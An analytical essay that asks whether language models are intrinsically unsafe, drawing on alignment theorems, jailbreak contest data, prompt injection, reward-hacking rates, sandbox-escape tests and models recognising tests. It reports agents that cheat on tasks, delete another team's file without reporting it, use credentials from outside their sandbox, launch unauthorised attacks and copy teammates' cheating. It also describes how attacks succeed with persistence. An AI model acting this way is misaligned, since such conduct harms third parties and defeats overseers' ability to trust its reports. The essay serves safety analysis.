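LeCun thinks language models are "intrinsically unsafe", according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. At a Paris conference in February 2025, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design. He contrasted these with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour). Fine-tuning makes bad answers less likely, but nothing in the model rules them out.

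In talks from 2023, LeCun gave this complaint a mathematical form. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the answer can never get back on course, then the chance that n tokens stay on course is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. At 5,000 tokens, the chance is below 1 percent.

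The formula is correct, but models can notice and correct their mistakes, so errors need not accumulate like this. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 finished, largely by itself, a black-hole calculation from 2003 that physicists had found too laborious to complete. A model that couldn't correct its errors would have little chance of doing that.

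Besides criticizing language models, LeCun argued in a debate reported by The Decoder that they cannot really plan and so pose no existential threat at present. The July attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, because agents built on language models kept up a coordinated operation for days. The attack fits his criticism better, since OpenAI did not want its agents to do this and its training did not prevent it.

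The guardrails in his preferred systems would depend on what those systems had learned about the world. If a system wrongly predicted that an action was harmless, its guardrails would allow the action. Someone would still have to measure how often this happened.

### Machines that maintain themselves

*The Control Problem* sets out the "substrate needs" argument, which concerns AI that no longer depends on people. Such a system would run the mines, chip factories and power stations that supply its replacement parts. Parts wear out, and their replacements vary. Variants that promote conditions for their own upkeep become more common, much as in natural selection, even if neither people nor the AI intended it.

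Machines and people need different conditions. Melting silicon takes more than 1,400°C and computers run best in the cold, while people have to stay near room temperature. The AI could try to protect people by detecting harmful side effects, comparing them with a target and correcting them, but it cannot track every effect its machinery has on the planet. The essay argues that the effects it misses will favour the machines and build up until people can no longer survive. If this is right, good intentions in the original AI would not prevent that outcome.

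The argument depends on the claim that the control needed always exceeds the control available, but the essay leaves out the formal reasoning for that claim. Natural selection needs variations that carry over from one copy to the next, but engineers can copy software exactly and check each copy, and a factory can scrap any part that doesn't match the drawing.

The human body faces a similar problem. Cells that divide too fast can crowd out their neighbours, and cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide. Yet most bodies keep such cells in check for decades. Whales have far more cells than people but don't get proportionally more cancer, so better defences can offset a larger number of possible failures. The comparison partly supports the essay, since the defences often fail in the end, but it also shows that selection alone does not determine how soon they fail. A prediction that a system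 will fail eventually cannot be compared with a yearly limit on risk, and Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable had the same problem.

The essay separates this prediction from the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee the chance of extinction will stay below any reasonable limit. The weaker claim is much easier to defend. Like Dobbe's objection to general-purpose AI, it supports refusing to build such machinery until somebody can provide that guarantee, but it does not show that the risk would exceed the limit.

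### What a proof could show

A mathematical proof could in principle cover designs that don't exist yet, which accident records and tests cannot do. Wolf, Wies and colleagues came closest to such a proof for language models in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They proved that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it completely, some prompt (input text) will make the behaviour likely again.

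"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats a model as a blend of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with a very small weight. Each sentence of a prompt can shift the balance between them. Suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million, and every sentence in a prompt fits it twice as well as the well-behaved one. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the ill-behaved component, so after 20 sentences the two are about equally likely. If the developers cut the starting weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the prompt needs only ten more sentences to reach the same point.

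The proof assumes that a real model behaves like such a blend, that the two components remain distinguishable from one sentence to the next, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. It shows that a suitable prompt exists but not how hard it would be to find. It also covers only the model, not any filter, length limit or identity check that a company puts around it.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Representation Engineering* (Wolf et al., 2024) examines one of these ways out, a method that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Under the paper's assumptions, the method can withstand hostile prompts, but it makes the model less useful. The benefit grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the loss grows with its square, so tripling a small change triples the benefit and multiplies the loss by nine. Small changes can therefore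 bring a benefit that is large relative to the loss.

The results for filters are less encouraging. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some models for which no efficient filter can tell every harmful prompt from a harmless one.

These theorems rule out perfect safety for certain designs. In terms of the formula, that means the risk is above zero, but a critic has to show that it is above the tolerance level. Similarly, a thief can guess any bank card's four-digit PIN, but if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the chance of success is only three in 10,000, which most people find tolerable. To get from the theorem about prompts to an estimate of risk, someone would have to estimate how many people will try, how many will succeed and how much harm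 a success would do.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety and security, held a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 percent worked. The rate was 0.3 percent for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4 percent for the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

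If every message had the same independent chance of working, someone who sent 20 messages would succeed about 6 percent of the time against the strongest model and 91 percent of the time against the weakest. With 1,000 messages, they would succeed 95 percent of the time against even the strongest. The theorem's warning about persistence therefore seems sound, but a company can still prevent most successes by closing an account after 20 suspicious messages. A 6 percent success rate may be acceptable when the sender wants rude jokes but far too high when they want help with a biological weapon.

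### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the best candidate for a fault that survives every redesign of a language model. It occurs when a model treats text it was given to process as instructions. For example, an AI assistant asked to summarise an email might instead follow an instruction the sender wrote in it.

Databases once had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection. Programmers found they could dependably prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why this doesn't work for language models. A model receives the user's request and the email it is asked to read as one stream of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the email begins and train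 the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. The NCSC therefore thinks the problem may never be fully fixed, and it describes the model as "inherently confusable".

The failure to keep instructions and data apart comes from how language models work, which is stronger evidence of a shared fault than any number of bad products would be. It doesn't prove that the fault would survive every redesign, because somebody might build a language model that separates the two internally. The NCSC said only that a full fix may never come.

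In the meantime, engineers can limit what a misled assistant can do. Kletz's rule about chemicals, that what you don't have can't leak, applies to permissions too. Suppose 10,000 hostile emails reach a company's assistants in a year, and 1 percent of them succeed in misleading one. If the assistants can only write summaries, the company gets 100 misleading summaries. If they can pay bills of any size, it may suffer 100 large thefts. If they can pay up to £50 without a person's approval, it can lose at most £5,000 this way, provided the staff read what they approve. The model is equally easy to mislead in all three cases.

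Engineers can also divide the work. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone, another reads the untrusted text but has no access to tools, and ordinary software controls where the information may go. The system completes somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected one and is poorly suited to jobs in which the next step should depend on what an email asks for.

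The NCSC advises against using a language model where the remaining risk would be intolerable. So prompt injection may make language models inherently unsafe for some jobs, such as paying unlimited sums in response to incoming mail, but not for others, such as summarising that mail. Models also differ a good deal in how well they resist it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron succeeded 94.3 percent of the time, apparently within 15 attempts.

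### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. According to Faisal, each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and Gray Swan repeats every version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. One agent, asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

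These are some of the results for the 20 models, as of December 2026:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, a wider spread than Airbus found between the first and fourth generations of jets. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. If models cheated simply because they are language models, these rates should be much closer together. Something developers do evidently affects the rate, though the table cannot show what.

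The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Cheating is also hard to measure because people and AI judges both miss some of it, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability tests.

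A low rate of cheating by a single agent may also be a poor guide to how a group will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

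If each of 256 agents has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating unprompted, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will, and the others may then copy it. Vaid's experiments don't establish that the most honest models would spread cheating this readily, but a buyer who plans to run hundreds of agents together should want them tested as a group.

### Outside the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misuse what they find far less often than earlier models did.

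Pogorelec reports that, in tests in a weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Changes to the model's environment also helped. O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules and giving the model a way to report a weakness.

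New versions do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result does not show whether they would get through in a finished product. Engineering can change the rate of attempts, but developers cannot yet count on each redesign to lower it.

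A test built to tempt a model also does not show how often it would misbehave in ordinary work, where such temptations may be rare. Yet misbehaviour during a test can affect people outside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

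The risk can rise even as the rate of misbehaviour falls. In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin", but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, according to a summary of the company's safety document, *Section 4a*. A passage reproduced in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card* helps to explain why. Because the model was so reliable, Anthropic's staff used it more widely, gave it more access and checked on it less often. For example, if a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but does a hundred times as much work and causes ten times as much damage when it fails, the expected damage is a hundred times higher.

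Anthropic's ratings fit this pattern. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating stayed at "low" for Mythos 5.2, despite the thirteenfold improvement in the sandbox. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating.

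### When a model recognises the test

All these rates come from tests, and models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

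Korzekwa's simulated organisms, which stopped reproducing quickly only in the test environment, show how this can spoil a measurement. Suppose a model misuses outside files in 39 percent of real cases, but recognises 92 percent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would record a rate of 3.1 percent, the same as for Mythos 5.2, even though the model behaved no better in real use.

This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that it happened. Developers had good reason to work on the sandbox problem after the summer's incidents, so real improvement probably explains most of the fall. But the 3.1 percent figure alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests, and this problem may get worse as models become more capable. That weakens the case for judging AI by its best measured design, because the design with the lowest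 score could be the one that is best at spotting tests.

Records of real use offer a partial check, and AI developers have far more of them than reactor operators do. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 monitored tasks without a serious failure would put the rate below one in 100,000, and a popular model can complete that many tasks very quickly. If the failure rate fell in real use as well as in tests, models recognizing the tests could not explain the improvement. However, the count leaves out any failure that the monitoring misses. If an agent deletes another team's file and doesn't report it, the task will be recorded as a success unless somebody notices that the file is missing.
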